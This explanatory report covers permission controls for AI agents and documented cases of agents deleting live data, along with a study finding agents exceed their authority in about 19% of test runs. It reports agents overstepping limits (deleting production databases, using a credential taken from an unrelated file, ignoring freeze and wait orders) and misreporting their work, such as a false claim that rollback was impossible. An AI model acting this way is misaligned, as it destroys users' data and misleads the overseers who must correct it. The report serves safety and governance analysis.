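# Permission requirements for autonomous AI agents, and how incidents press lawmakers to act

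## What is an AI agent permitted to do, and who decides?

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that carries out tasks by taking actions through software tools, rather than only producing text. When a customer complains about a missing parcel, an agent can look up the order, issue a refund and close the complaint, while a chatbot can only write a reply. Companies use agents to write and run software, process documents and answer customers. Some agents have deleted files or changed live systems without being asked, and lawmakers in several countries are now working on rules about what an agent may do, who must be able to stop it and who is responsible for any damage it causes. Much of the vocabulary of those rules comes from computer security, where people had to decide who may do what on a shared machine long before agents existed.

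### How an agent acts

Most current agents run on a large language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text and responds to text with more text. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes a repeating loop of three steps: the model plans how to make progress, the agent acts through its tools, and the outcome returns to the model as new input. Ordinary software around the model, which engineers call the harness, keeps the loop running.

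The model has no direct connection to a bank account or a database. It writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in the details, such as "refund, order 3107, €60". *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model receives a list of available tools, and that the host software executes the model's call and returns the result. To execute the call, the host software usually has to present a credential, a password, key or token that the receiving system accepts as proof of the right to act. The receiving system then accepts or refuses the request. Surapani and colleagues insist that "the model proposes" and that the surrounding system must still decide.

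Older business software also sends requests with credentials, but its programmers fixed the sequence of steps in advance. An AI agent is given a goal and works out the steps as it runs, so it can complete its task while exceeding its permission. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that must prepare a report from approved records. It can process the records locally or send them to an outside service. Both routes produce the report, but the second discloses the records to another company, and permission to read a document does not include permission to share it.

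### Instruction, access and authority

An AI agent's permission can mean what it is technically able to do to a system or account, or what somebody has formally allowed it to do there. Discussions of agents often confuse both with the text of the agent's instructions.

Instructing a model to "never refund more than €100" makes large refunds less likely, because models usually follow such instructions, but it does not block a larger request from reaching the payment system. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, explains in its documentation for Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software, that the Claude Code program enforces the permission rules, not the model. A user's prompt can influence what the model tries to do, but it does not change what the program allows.

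Technical access consists of the tools and credentials the agent can use. If the payment system limits the refund agent's credential to refunds of €100 or less, it rejects a €101 refund regardless of the model's input or whether the model followed its instructions.

An AI agent gets its authority from its principal, the person or organisation it acts for, and a principal can delegate only the powers it has. A clerk who is not allowed to approve a €1,000 refund cannot authorise an agent to pay one, even if the clerk's password gives access to the refund screen.

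Only a lack of technical access stops an agent's action by itself. An instruction works if the model follows it. A lack of authority matters only if somebody has built a check for it, or afterwards, when somebody complains or sues. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, illustrates this with an invented case. A company gives an agent broad power to write files so that it can install security updates. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The employee has no authority to order the logs deleted, but the agent deletes them because its access allows it and no other check prevents it.

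The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described a real case from August 2026 that involved no malice. An AI assistant booking gym classes for a user changed the booking system to reserve them earlier than the gym permitted, and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved the removal, but the booking system accepted the change and the assistant could not undo it.

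Plain-language instructions are likely to leave such gaps. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) gives the example "Handle my travel", which sets no spending limit and doesn't specify whether the agent may buy a non-refundable ticket. A human assistant would fill in much of this from experience, or ask. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, argues that organisations have long tolerated broad access for employees because they are restrained by other controls, such as professional judgement, supervision and the prospect of losing their job. Some of these controls, such as a second person's approval, can be built into software. But an agent has no career to lose, and an employer cannot assume that it will notice an exceptional situation and hold back.

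Technical limits also have gaps. Anthropic says that a Claude Code rule blocking commands that begin with "git push", which send code to a shared repository, does not block the same command written slightly differently. For a limit that does not depend on wording, Anthropic recommends restricting the files and network connections that the agent's commands can reach.

### An example: the refund agent

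Suppose an online shoe shop uses an agent to answer refund requests. The shop is the principal. Its head of customer service has decided the following before the agent handles its first message.

| Question | The shop's decision |
|---|---|
| What may it read? | The refund policy, and the orders and delivery records of the customer who is writing |
| What may it change? | The status of a refund request; it may also pay refunds of up to €100 to the card that paid for the order |
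| What needs approval? | Any refund above €100, and any refund more than 30 days after delivery |
| What is out of reach? | Card details, other customers' orders, its own limits and its own log |
| Who can stop it? | The supervisor on duty, the head of customer service and, for payments, the payment company |

A customer writes to a shop that a €60 pair of shoes never arrived. Before the shop's AI agent can issue a refund, the customer logs in to the website and the agent's software presents its credential to the payment system. Both steps are authentication, which only establishes who is asking. Authorisation is the decision that a given person or program may take a given action, in this case that this agent may refund €60 for this order to this card. An agent can be authenticated but not authorised, for example if the order belongs to somebody else. Widely used credentials are often too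 coarse to specify which particular actions are authorised. Surapani and colleagues point out that a token for sending email typically records that its holder may send email, but not to whom or for what task. A token for refunds may likewise contain no maximum amount and no link to a particular customer, in which case the shop has to enforce both limits elsewhere.

The principle of least privilege requires that a user or program get only the access its task needs. Giving the refund agent the finance director's login would be quicker, but that login opens everything. In another of the six agencies' scenarios, a company takes a similar shortcut and gives a purchasing agent wide access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker who takes over one minor tool in the agent's workflow can then alter contracts and approve payments. Security engineers call this pattern a confused deputy: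 someone who lacks a permission gets a program that has it to act for them. A dishonest customer could try the same on the shop by hiding a line in a complaint that tells the agent to refund ten other orders. With the access in the table, the agent could not pay those refunds even if the model followed that instruction. Least privilege is harder to apply to agents than to older software, though, because nobody knows in advance exactly which steps a task will take. The United States National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sought advice on how to apply it to agents, among other questions, in a draft paper of February 2026.

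Delegation means passing some of a principal's authority to an agent, or from one agent to another. The shop delegates to the refund agent, which may in turn ask a second agent to check the courier's records. That second agent needs to read tracking data but should not be able to make payments. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) requires every delegation in a chain to narrow authority in this way, and lets each one carry conditions such as an expiry time. The agent also needs its own identity. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for digital identity, found that agents often act indistinguishably from the users they serve. If the refund agent worked under a clerk's login, the shop's records would attribute its refunds to the clerk.

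When a customer asks for a €240 refund, the request goes to an approval gate, where the system holds an action until a person allows it. A supervisor sees the order, the amount and the reason, and approves or declines the refund.

Later that day the supervisor notices thirty small refunds going to one card and withdraws the agent's right to pay. This is called revocation, and it can happen while a task is running. *Delegation Rights* (2026) argues that revocation should both cancel active credentials and stop pending actions. Shajari describes a trading agent whose order passes every check and then waits in a queue. Meanwhile, new evidence leads the system to cut the agent's trading limit. If the software that processes the queue doesn't check the order again, it will make a trade that is no longer allowed. The shop has the same problem with twelve refunds waiting in its queue, and can solve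 it by checking authorisation again at the moment of payment.

The log records what the agent did, when, under whose authorisation and whether anybody approved it. It prevents nothing directly, but without it the shop could not find the thirty refunds or establish who set the limit that allowed them. The six agencies advise operators not to give agents write access to the logs, since an agent with that access can damage its own record.

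Several parties decide what the refund agent may do. The shop sets the limits within its contract with the payment company, which can refuse a transaction that the shop would allow. The customer can ask for anything but cannot raise the limits. If the checks are in place, the model can only select which permitted action to request.

### Approving actions and supervising a running system

Human oversight is people's ability to understand, supervise, interrupt and correct a system while it runs. One way to provide it is an approval gate, which requires the agent to wait for a person's agreement before acting. Another is supervision, in which the agent acts without waiting while people watch and step in if something looks wrong. The six agencies recommend both, along with audits afterwards and actions that operators can reverse.

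Supervision depends on somebody noticing a problem in time, and the agencies warn that agents can work faster than people can monitor them. The shop can accept that risk for €60 refunds, because a late discovery costs it a few hundred euros. But a supervisor who notices even a minute late can't reverse an action that nobody can undo, such as deleting the only copy of the order history.

Asking a person for approval is useful only if they read what they approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users accept 97% of the permission requests that Claude Code shows them. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone proves little. Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, in which one request per session showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time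 overall, but the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests. A separate program that automatically reviews each action blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making that program, rather than personal approval, the normal setting for many customers. The testers also worked in a prepared environment where a mistake could not hurt them, and people may take more care with their own systems. That difference does not explain the decline over a session as easily. The decline also fits Anthropic's finding that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval but only 3% of individual actions. People seem to read a request when it is rare and covers something substantial.

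This is a reason for the shop to set a gate at €100 rather than on every refund. Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems, the live systems that customers use. Under the automatic setting, a second program gives most of the approvals, so that setting alone would not satisfy a rule that requires human approval.

### Providers, deployers and the kinds of rule

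AI laws commonly divide duties between the provider, which develops an AI system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it in its work. If the shoe shop bought its refund agent from a software company, that company is the provider and the shop is the deployer. A third firm may have developed the underlying model. The provider determines how the agent behaves by default and whether it has a working stop function. The deployer usually issues the credentials and sets the €100 limit. When an agent does damage, the provider, the deployer or both can be the cause.

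The rules that apply to AI agents differ in legal force. Organisations covered by a binding law must comply from the date it applies, and an authority or a court can enforce it. A bill is a proposal before a legislature that obliges nobody until it passes, and many never do.

The six agencies' voluntary guidance advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, but a company does not break the law merely by ignoring it. Some official documents are at an earlier stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), the NIST draft, consists mostly of questions and was open for comment until April 2, 2026. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the announcement of a conference talk for November, reports over 600 formal responses.

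The Model Context Protocol (2026), a widely used technical standard for connecting models to tools, states that there "SHOULD" always be a human who can deny a tool call. In such standards, "MUST" marks a requirement and "SHOULD" marks a recommendation, so a developer can build an agent that never asks a human for permission and still conform. Even a "MUST" has no legal force unless a law or contract requires compliance with the standard.

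Liability rules decide who pays after harm has occurred. They don't require a statute about agents, because contract and negligence law already cover much of what an agent can do wrong. If the refund agent sends €5,000 to a stranger, the shop may try to recover the money from the stranger or from the software company, and a court may ask whether the shop took reasonable care. Voluntary guidance can then serve as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

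## What went wrong when agents deleted things without permission?

Since July 2025, several people have publicly reported that an AI agent deleted a live database, a mailbox or a folder of files without their permission. Most of these reports began as posts on X or Reddit by the person who lost the data. In the two best-documented cases, at Replit and PocketOS, a company behind the system also confirmed the deletion and changed its product. The evidence for the other cases is weaker, and one widely reported case may not have involved an agent.

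### Replit: a deletion during a code freeze

Replit runs a platform where a user describes a program in ordinary language and an agent writes and runs it. Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software companies, tried the platform in July 2025 and posted about it on X. NDTV describes the trial as a 12-day experiment.

The agent deleted Lemkin's live database during a "code and action freeze", when nothing in the live system was supposed to change. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent had also been instructed to "always show all proposed changes before implementing" (SFist, 2025), but it ran the commands without showing Lemkin anything first.

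Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed on July 20 that an agent "in development" had deleted data from the production database. He wrote that this was "unacceptable and should never be possible". Replit did not yet automatically separate the database for building and testing a program from the one that served its users, so the agent could reach live data through its ordinary working access.

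When Lemkin then asked about restoring the database, the agent wrongly replied that a rollback, which returns a system to an earlier saved state, was impossible because it had destroyed every version. In a post that LatestLY reproduced, Lemkin reported that "the rollback did work". The Stack called the episode a social media storm and criticised Lemkin for accepting the model's word. Masad pointed out that Replit had backups and a one-click restore for a whole project. The criticism is fair about the recovery, but it does not explain why the agent changed a frozen database.

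Replit began separating development and production databases automatically, started work on staging environments (test copies of a live system) and promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem. Tom's Hardware expected the freeze command to work properly in future, which suggests that in July 2025 it was only an instruction to the model. Lemkin's posts are the only source for his further complaint that the agent had used fake data and reports to hide bugs.

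### PocketOS: a token in an unrelated file

PocketOS is a small company that makes software car-rental businesses use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. It kept its database with Railway, a cloud hosting company. On Friday, April 24, 2026, PocketOS founder Jer Crane was using the agent in Cursor, a code editor, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as the model.

There are two first-hand accounts of the deletion. Crane wrote *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* about 30 hours afterward, while he still believed that three months of data were gone. Abdelwahab, Railway's head of solutions, gave the company's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Both men had something at stake, since Crane had already contacted lawyers and Abdelwahab used his post to promote Railway's tools for agents, but their accounts agree on the deletion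 itself.

The agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment when it encountered a credential mismatch. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, the unit of storage that holds a database on Railway, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. It needed a credential to do so and found one in a file unrelated to its task, a token that Crane had created to add and remove web addresses. It used the token to send a single deletion request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs give Railway commands. The volume held the production database, and Crane said the deletion took nine seconds.

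Railway's system accepted the request because the token was valid. Someone deleting the same volume through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to change their mind, but a deletion through the API took effect at once, without confirmation. Crane also lost access to the backups, because Railway stored them in the same volume. The latest copy he could restore was three months old.

On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping his customers reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Reports based on his first post, such as Good Morning America's, say three months of bookings and new customer accounts were lost.

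That loss was temporary. Railway also keeps backups at another site in case of hardware failure or natural disaster, and Abdelwahab wrote that the customer was "back up with all their data". Crane confirmed the recovery in an April 27 post that appears in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). The lasting harm was a weekend of disruption and any remaining work to reconcile the accounts.

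Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about the token. Crane wrote that every Railway token gave full control, whatever its purpose, and that nothing had warned him of this. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, for one workspace, one project or one environment within a project, but conceded that Railway's screens did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest route produced a token with too much access. His reply answers only part of Crane's complaint, because the narrower tokens he describes limit where a token works. Crane also wanted to limit what a token could do, so that one for web addresses could never delete storage. A token confined to the production environment might still have been able to delete the production volume.

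Railway had notice of the danger before the PocketOS incident. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on the company's help forum, a customer reported deleting the wrong volume, which contained production data, on April 13, eleven days before the incident. A Railway employee replied that the API's deletion command was immediate and permanent, as the documentation noted.

After the PocketOS incident, Railway made API deletions reversible for 48 hours, applied the same delay to deleting backups, and promised to reconsider how customers choose a token's access. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic by the time PocketOS's data was restored. Railway's delay does not cover every kind of loss. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a later customer, docrocket-mad, had erased a database's contents but left its volume in place. The first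 reply was that Railway could do nothing without backups. When the customer cited the PocketOS recovery and asked for Railway's engineers to take up the case, the answer was that the situation was completely different and lacked the safeguards that had applied to PocketOS.

### What the agents' confessions are worth

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, its reply included the words "I violated every principle I was given". Much of the news coverage led with the reply, and Crane treated it as the agent's testimony. Replit's agent had produced something similar nine months earlier, writing that it had "panicked" and calling its actions a "catastrophic failure of judgment". When Lemkin had it rate the damage on a 100-point scale of data catastrophe, it answered 95.

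A language model answers a question about its motives like any other question, by generating text that fits the conversation so far. The conversation usually includes the commands the agent ran, so the agent can correctly describe what happened. It also includes messages from an upset user who wants an explanation, and Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* notes earlier findings that agents can write to please the user. The agent is therefore likely to apologize whatever caused the deletion.

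Railway confirmed the token and the command described in the PocketOS agent's account. The agent also wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, which fits the events but can't be checked. Its claim to have broken every rule looks exaggerated. By its own account, it broke an instruction never to guess. But it also quoted a rule against running destructive commands in git, a program for tracking changes to code, unless the user asks for them. The deletion was a request to a hosting company's API, so it went against the purpose of that rule but not its wording.

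The Replit case gives a more direct reason for caution, because the agent that said it had panicked also said, wrongly, that nobody could restore the database.

### OpenClaw: an instruction to wait

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and connect to email and other services. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, works on making AI systems act as people intend. In February 2026, she posted on X that her OpenClaw agent had started deleting her email after she had told it to wait.

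According to TechBriefly (2026), the agent had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox. Yue then connected her much larger main inbox and asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete. Her message ended "don't action until I tell you to", but the agent began deleting anyway. She could not stop it from her phone and said she ran to the computer "like I was defusing a bomb".

The agent needed only read access to suggest deletions, but its connection to the account also let it delete emails. The number of emails lost is uncertain. TechBriefly reports more than 200. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the organisation's incident monitor, reports hundreds. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, says only that the agent "tried to delete" emails. It is also unclear how many Yue recovered,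 or whether OpenClaw's developers changed anything in response.

Yue links the failure to the length of the task. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long session fills that window, the agent's software condenses the earlier text so that work can continue, which engineers call compaction. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that Yue's large inbox seems to have triggered compaction. If the condensed version left out the order to wait, the model carried on without an instruction that Yue reasonably believed was still in force.

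Compaction would explain the first deletions better than the agent's failure to stop, because Yue sent her stop messages while the deletions were under way. Another user suggested that OpenClaw's settings had told the agent to be proactive. Yue answered that she had removed every such instruction she could find but might have missed one, and that she had not worked out the cause. She called the episode a "rookie mistake", according to 404 Media. All of these reports are based on her posts, so she is the only witness, though she is well qualified and has little to gain from the story.

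### Authorised work on the wrong target

In other cases the agent did roughly what its user had asked, but on live data. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* records one from July 28, 2026. A developer on Reddit had given Claude Opus 5, running in Claude Code, access to the production database of a personal project and left it to repair the database's structure. The agent used Prisma, a database tool, to compare two versions of the structure. For this, Prisma needs a disposable "shadow" database that it can empty and rebuild. The agent's command gave the production database's address as the shadow's, and Prisma deleted all 22 tables.

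The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content. The source is a pseudonymous Reddit post that two technical websites retold. The entry lists no response from Anthropic.

A similar loss two weeks earlier involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1672* describes how software engineer Bruno Lemos asked the agent to generate sample data for testing on his own machine. The agent ran the project's tests and then a clean-up that emptied the users table and everything linked to it. The project's settings listed the live database's address as the test database's, so a person running the same clean-up would have erased the same data.

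Other users of GPT-5.6 reported losing files that month. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI investigated "a handful" of reports, and Willison (2026) reproduced his findings. The deletions mostly happened when users had given the agent full access and turned off its sandbox, which confines a program to a limited part of the computer. The model tried to point the setting that names the user's home folder to a temporary folder, then deleted the real home folder by mistake. Sottiaux called this "an honest mistake", but OpenAI accepted that it should not happen even without the protections, as The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports, and began adding safeguards and steering users towards safer settings.

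Alexey Grigorev, an engineer, had the same kind of accident with Claude Code while updating a website. Fortune (2026) traces it to a setup mistake on a new laptop, which left the automation unable to distinguish real systems from duplicates that it could safely remove. The agent destroyed the live site, including a database with years of course material. Grigorev restored the data with help from Amazon's cloud support, and wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" by letting it carry out the changes from start to finish.

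### The Swedish television edit

In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of the second season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality show. Gil (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show*, notes that the claim came from unnamed sources, who said the production company, Mastiff, had given the agent access to its server. The broadcaster, TV4, moved the season's start from November 22 to 2027. *Aftonbladet* put the loss at hundreds of days of work, according to Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026).

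The story spread quickly in English. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* presented it as another case of an agent deleting something it should not have, though the article also mentioned TV4's finding that "the human factor" was responsible. TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, told *Aftonbladet* that a backup had failed. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reported that the broadcaster's investigation found human error and that AI was not involved. The raw footage survived, so the editors could cut the season again.

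TV4 has an interest in how the loss is explained, but its own explanation, human error and a failed backup, is unflattering. The competing account comes from unnamed sources who did not identify the agent, its task or its instructions. On this evidence, the lost season should not be counted as an agent incident.

### Was the model at fault, or its access?

Each documented case partly supports two views. Some people conclude that the model overstepped by doing something that nobody had asked for or that somebody had forbidden. Others blame the people who gave it access it should never have had. One reader, commenting on Tom's Hardware's article about PocketOS, asked why anyone would let an agent run a command that deletes a volume.

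| Case | Facts that point to the model | Facts that point to the access |
|---|---|---|
| Replit | It changed a frozen system, then gave a false account of recovery | An agent at work on development could alter production data |
| PocketOS | Nobody asked for a deletion, and it used a credential from outside its task | One token opened the whole account, and the API deleted at once |
| OpenClaw | It deleted email after an instruction to wait | It could delete email when its task was to make suggestions |
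| Claude Opus 5 | It named the live database as a disposable one | The developer had given it access to production |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (Lemos) | It ran a clean-up against live data during a request for sample data | The project's settings listed the live database as the test one |

The argument for blaming access is that mistakes are normal. People mistype commands and run scripts on the wrong server, so engineers keep test systems apart from live ones. The customer who deleted the wrong Railway volume on April 13 made much the same error as Crane's agent and had the same lack of protection. On this view, a model's mistake should take a few minutes to fix, and it becomes a disaster only if somebody has connected the model to the only convenient copy of a company's data. The companies' fixes fit this view, because they would also limit the damage from a careless person. Replit separated its databases,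 and Railway delayed its deletions.

But access alone does not fully explain these incidents. Crane's agent had no authority to delete anything, yet it did the equivalent of taking a key from an unrelated folder and using it to delete a storage volume, which most employees would not do. Abdelwahab, whose company had an interest in stressing the agent's role, wrote that it "wasn't told to delete a database", and Crane agrees. Access to a database also does not explain why Replit's agent wrote that a rollback was impossible. OpenAI acknowledged a problem in the model itself in its safety evaluation of GPT-5.6, which had a greater tendency than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what users intended, though at low rates.

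Buying a better model would not obviously help either. Crane stressed that he was paying for Anthropic's flagship model and had written safety rules into his project. He concluded that instructions to a model are "advisory, not enforcing", and blamed Cursor and Railway for relying on them or offering nothing stronger.

The two readings are compatible as explanations of cause, since each deletion needed both a model that issued the command and a system that carried it out. They disagree about who should have acted differently, and the answer varies by case. For Lemos's database, the access reading explains nearly everything, because the project's settings were wrong before the agent started. The Claude Opus 5 case is closer to an ordinary technical error, made more harmful by the access the developer chose. The Replit case best supports the model reading, because the prohibition was clear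 and the vendor did not dispute the breach. Yue's instruction was just as clear, but if compaction removed it, the fault lies partly in the software around the model.

The PocketOS deletion is the hardest to assign to a single cause. Nobody gave the agent the token it used, so it is not quite accurate to say that people gave it access. Crane left the token in a file, Railway's default made it far more powerful than he realised, and Cursor's agent could read the file and send the request. Crane, Railway and Cursor could each have prevented the deletion, and so could a model that stopped to ask about the mismatch.

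In all five cases in the table, the agent could reach live data and the deletion took effect before anybody reviewed it. The only safeguard, if there was one, was a written instruction. Recovery depended on copies that the agent had not destroyed. Lemkin had Replit's rollback and Crane had Railway's off-site backups, although neither knew at first that his data had survived.

Lemkin, Crane and Yue, the users who came forward, each had a public following or a story that reporters wanted, and each had lost something whose absence was obvious. People notice within minutes that a database is missing, but they may never notice that an agent has altered a few of its records.

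## How often do agents exceed the authority they were given?

Nobody knows how often AI agents exceed their authority in everyday use. In a laboratory test from October 2026, agents did something their user had not authorised in 19.2% of runs. One security company has counted 188 public reports of damage that involved no attacker. In surveys sponsored by other software companies, between 31% and 98% of respondents report trouble with an agent. The figures differ so much mainly because they measure different things.

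### A test of 286 tasks

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory test by researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon University. They rebuilt 44 documented cases in which an agent had exceeded its authority, each as a task in a simulated environment. They then varied the setting, the stakes or the source of pressure to produce 242 more tasks in ten areas, including office work, shopping, finance and healthcare.

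Each task has an instruction from the user, a list of outcomes that count as finishing the job, and a list of actions the user has not authorised. A run counts as a violation if the agent takes any of those unauthorised actions, even if it does no damage. In one task, the user asked the agent to find out why a program would not compile and to consult a forum. The agent used the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code, then reported the correct fix, so the run counted as both a completed task and a violation.

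Nothing in the simulated environment blocks the listed actions, and the agent can always finish the job without them. The test therefore measures what agents do when only their interpretation of the instruction limits them.

Zhang and colleagues tested four models in three harnesses, at low and high reasoning effort (how much a model works through a problem before it acts). Each of the 24 combinations attempted every task once, for 6,864 runs in total. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, judged the records of these runs. A person who checked 100 of the records agreed with 97 of its verdicts on authorisation.

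| Model | Violations, low effort | Violations, high effort | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 17.0% | 13.9% | 95.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (Anthropic) | 16.2% | 19.6% | 95.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 19.7% | 19.6% | 83.1% |
| GLM 5.3 (Z.ai) | 24.1% | 23.2% | 94.8% |

Of all the combinations of model, effort level and harness, GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort in OpenAI's harness had the lowest violation rate, 10.5%, and GLM 5.3 at the same effort and in the same harness had the highest, 26.6%. GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in 13.5% of its runs in OpenAI's harness but 18.9% in Anthropic's, so a violation rate can't be attributed to the model alone. Skill at the task made no visible difference, since 19.1% of the runs that finished the job contained a violation, almost exactly the overall rate.

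Many of the tasks contain an ordinary source of confusion, such as a vague instruction, an outdated order still in the agent's memory, or a permitted route that takes more steps than a forbidden shortcut. Others contain malicious text, such as a forged approval. In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents exceeded their authority in 23.5% of runs with ordinary confusion and 17.6% of runs with malicious text. Developers have worked hard to make agents resist planted commands, which may explain part of the gap. Even with defences against attackers, agents would still often exceed their authority.

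Agents were not clearly more careful when a violation would do damage. In 91 other pairs, they overstepped in 17.9% of runs where the action caused direct harm and in 20.8% of runs where it did not. This difference could easily be due to chance.

#### Did anything reduce the rate?

Zhang and colleagues found that more reasoning effort made no overall difference, with violations in 19.3% of runs at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. More effort seemed to reduce violations by GPT-5.6 Sol and increase those by Claude Sonnet 5. The study did not test technical limits or approval gates.

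Agents could also contact a simulated user. They overstepped in 14.0% of runs in which they did so before finishing the task, and in 21.6% of the other runs. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for model, harness, reasoning effort and subject area. This does not prove that asking prevents violations, because agents may ask more often in tasks where the limits are easier to see. In 214 of the 313 runs in which an agent both overstepped and contacted the user, it made contact only after the first violation.

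The simulated user knew exactly where the boundary was and had instructions to refuse anything beyond it. Anthropic's experiment with professional testers showed that real people are less reliable, so a company that relied on questions from its agents would probably benefit less.

#### What the 19.2% means

Zhang and colleagues' 19.2% rate depends on their choice of tasks, which they built around situations in which agents had already overstepped. Most everyday requests probably don't involve such situations, so the evidence doesn't support their statement that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to go too far in one of them. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes another test, by Yubin Qu of Griffith University and colleagues, that gives coding agents only harmless requests, such as a clean-up job. A rate from that test would not be comparable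 with the 19.2%.

Other features of the test lower the figure. The judge looked only for the listed actions, so an agent that overstepped in some other way passed. Runs had a limit of five minutes and 35 turns, so the test left out long sessions, where an agent can lose track of an early instruction, as Summer Yue believes hers did. Comparisons between models are more reliable than the 19.2% figure, because every model faced the same tasks.

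Zhang and colleagues also ran 30 of the tasks three times in every combination. In 24.3% of cases, an agent overstepped at least once in three attempts at the same task. If violations occurred at random at the overall rate, the figure would be about 47%. Agents evidently tend to fail repeatedly on the same tasks, which is useful to a company that tests an agent on the company's own tasks before giving it access.

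### Collections of real cases

For *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) gathered 7,246 public records of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026, using incident databases, research, the security press and online forums. They sorted the records with Claude Opus 4.7, reviewed the results by hand, and ended with 344 verified cases relevant to businesses. They report that in 188 of these, an AI system directly harmed an organisation without an outside attacker. They did the work for Cyera, which sells products for monitoring and protecting AI agents and so gains if companies consider agents dangerous.

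The largest group of cases, 65, involves the well-known problem of deleted data or code. Another 30 involve interrupted services, 23 involve false or corrupted records that nobody noticed at first, and 19 involve lost money. In one case, a user asked Claude Code to close a single cryptocurrency position, and it moved almost the whole balance, about 1,446 USDT (a digital currency that tracks the dollar), to another trading account.

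The count of 188 cases is uncertain. The published categories add up to 218, which matches neither 188 nor 344, and Halamish and Tokarev describe the 188 in one place as cases without an attacker and in another as cases involving companies' production environments. Some of their examples do not concern an agent's authority, such as customer records from the retailer Sears in a publicly accessible database. They also write that PocketOS permanently lost some data, although Jer Crane had confirmed the recovery a month before they published.

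Halamish and Tokarev counted only 27 cases from January to November 2025, but the number rose sharply from December. They attribute the rise to the spread of coding agents, which is plausible. But the number of cases would rise with use even if each agent became safer, and also if people became more willing to report. Distinguishing between these explanations would require dividing the cases by the number of tasks that agents carried out, which nobody knows. The count also misses incidents that companies keep private or never discover. Halamish and Tokarev expect such omissions to be common for leaked passwords and excessive access.

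The incident monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has similar limits. AI generates the summaries and the reasons for each classification, and the OECD warns readers not to report them as its official views. The OECD's entry *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* still lists the loss of "all backups", although Railway had another copy.

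Some entries in the monitor also cover surveys or forecasts rather than individual events. OECD's *AI Agents Cause Security Incidents and Raise Corporate Risk Concerns* (2025) summarises a survey by SailPoint, which sells access-control software, so one entry represents an unknown number of incidents at many companies. OECD's *Rubrik Research Warns of Security Gaps* (2026) covers a forecast by another security company, which the monitor classifies as a "hazard" because it describes harm that could happen. A count of entries combines these with actual deletions. Cyera's collection also draws on the OECD's data, so it and the monitor are not independent evidence that incidents are increasing.

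Incident collections are still the best source on how agents cause damage and what limits it. Unlike a simulated task, a verified case proves that a type of failure can happen outside a laboratory.

### Surveys of companies

The Harris Poll surveyed 685 chief information officers in eight countries for Dataiku, which sells software for building and managing AI agents. In the UK, 53% said they had seen an agent break company policy in a way that affected the business or its customers, compared with 31% across all eight countries (The News International, *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent went rogue*, 2026).

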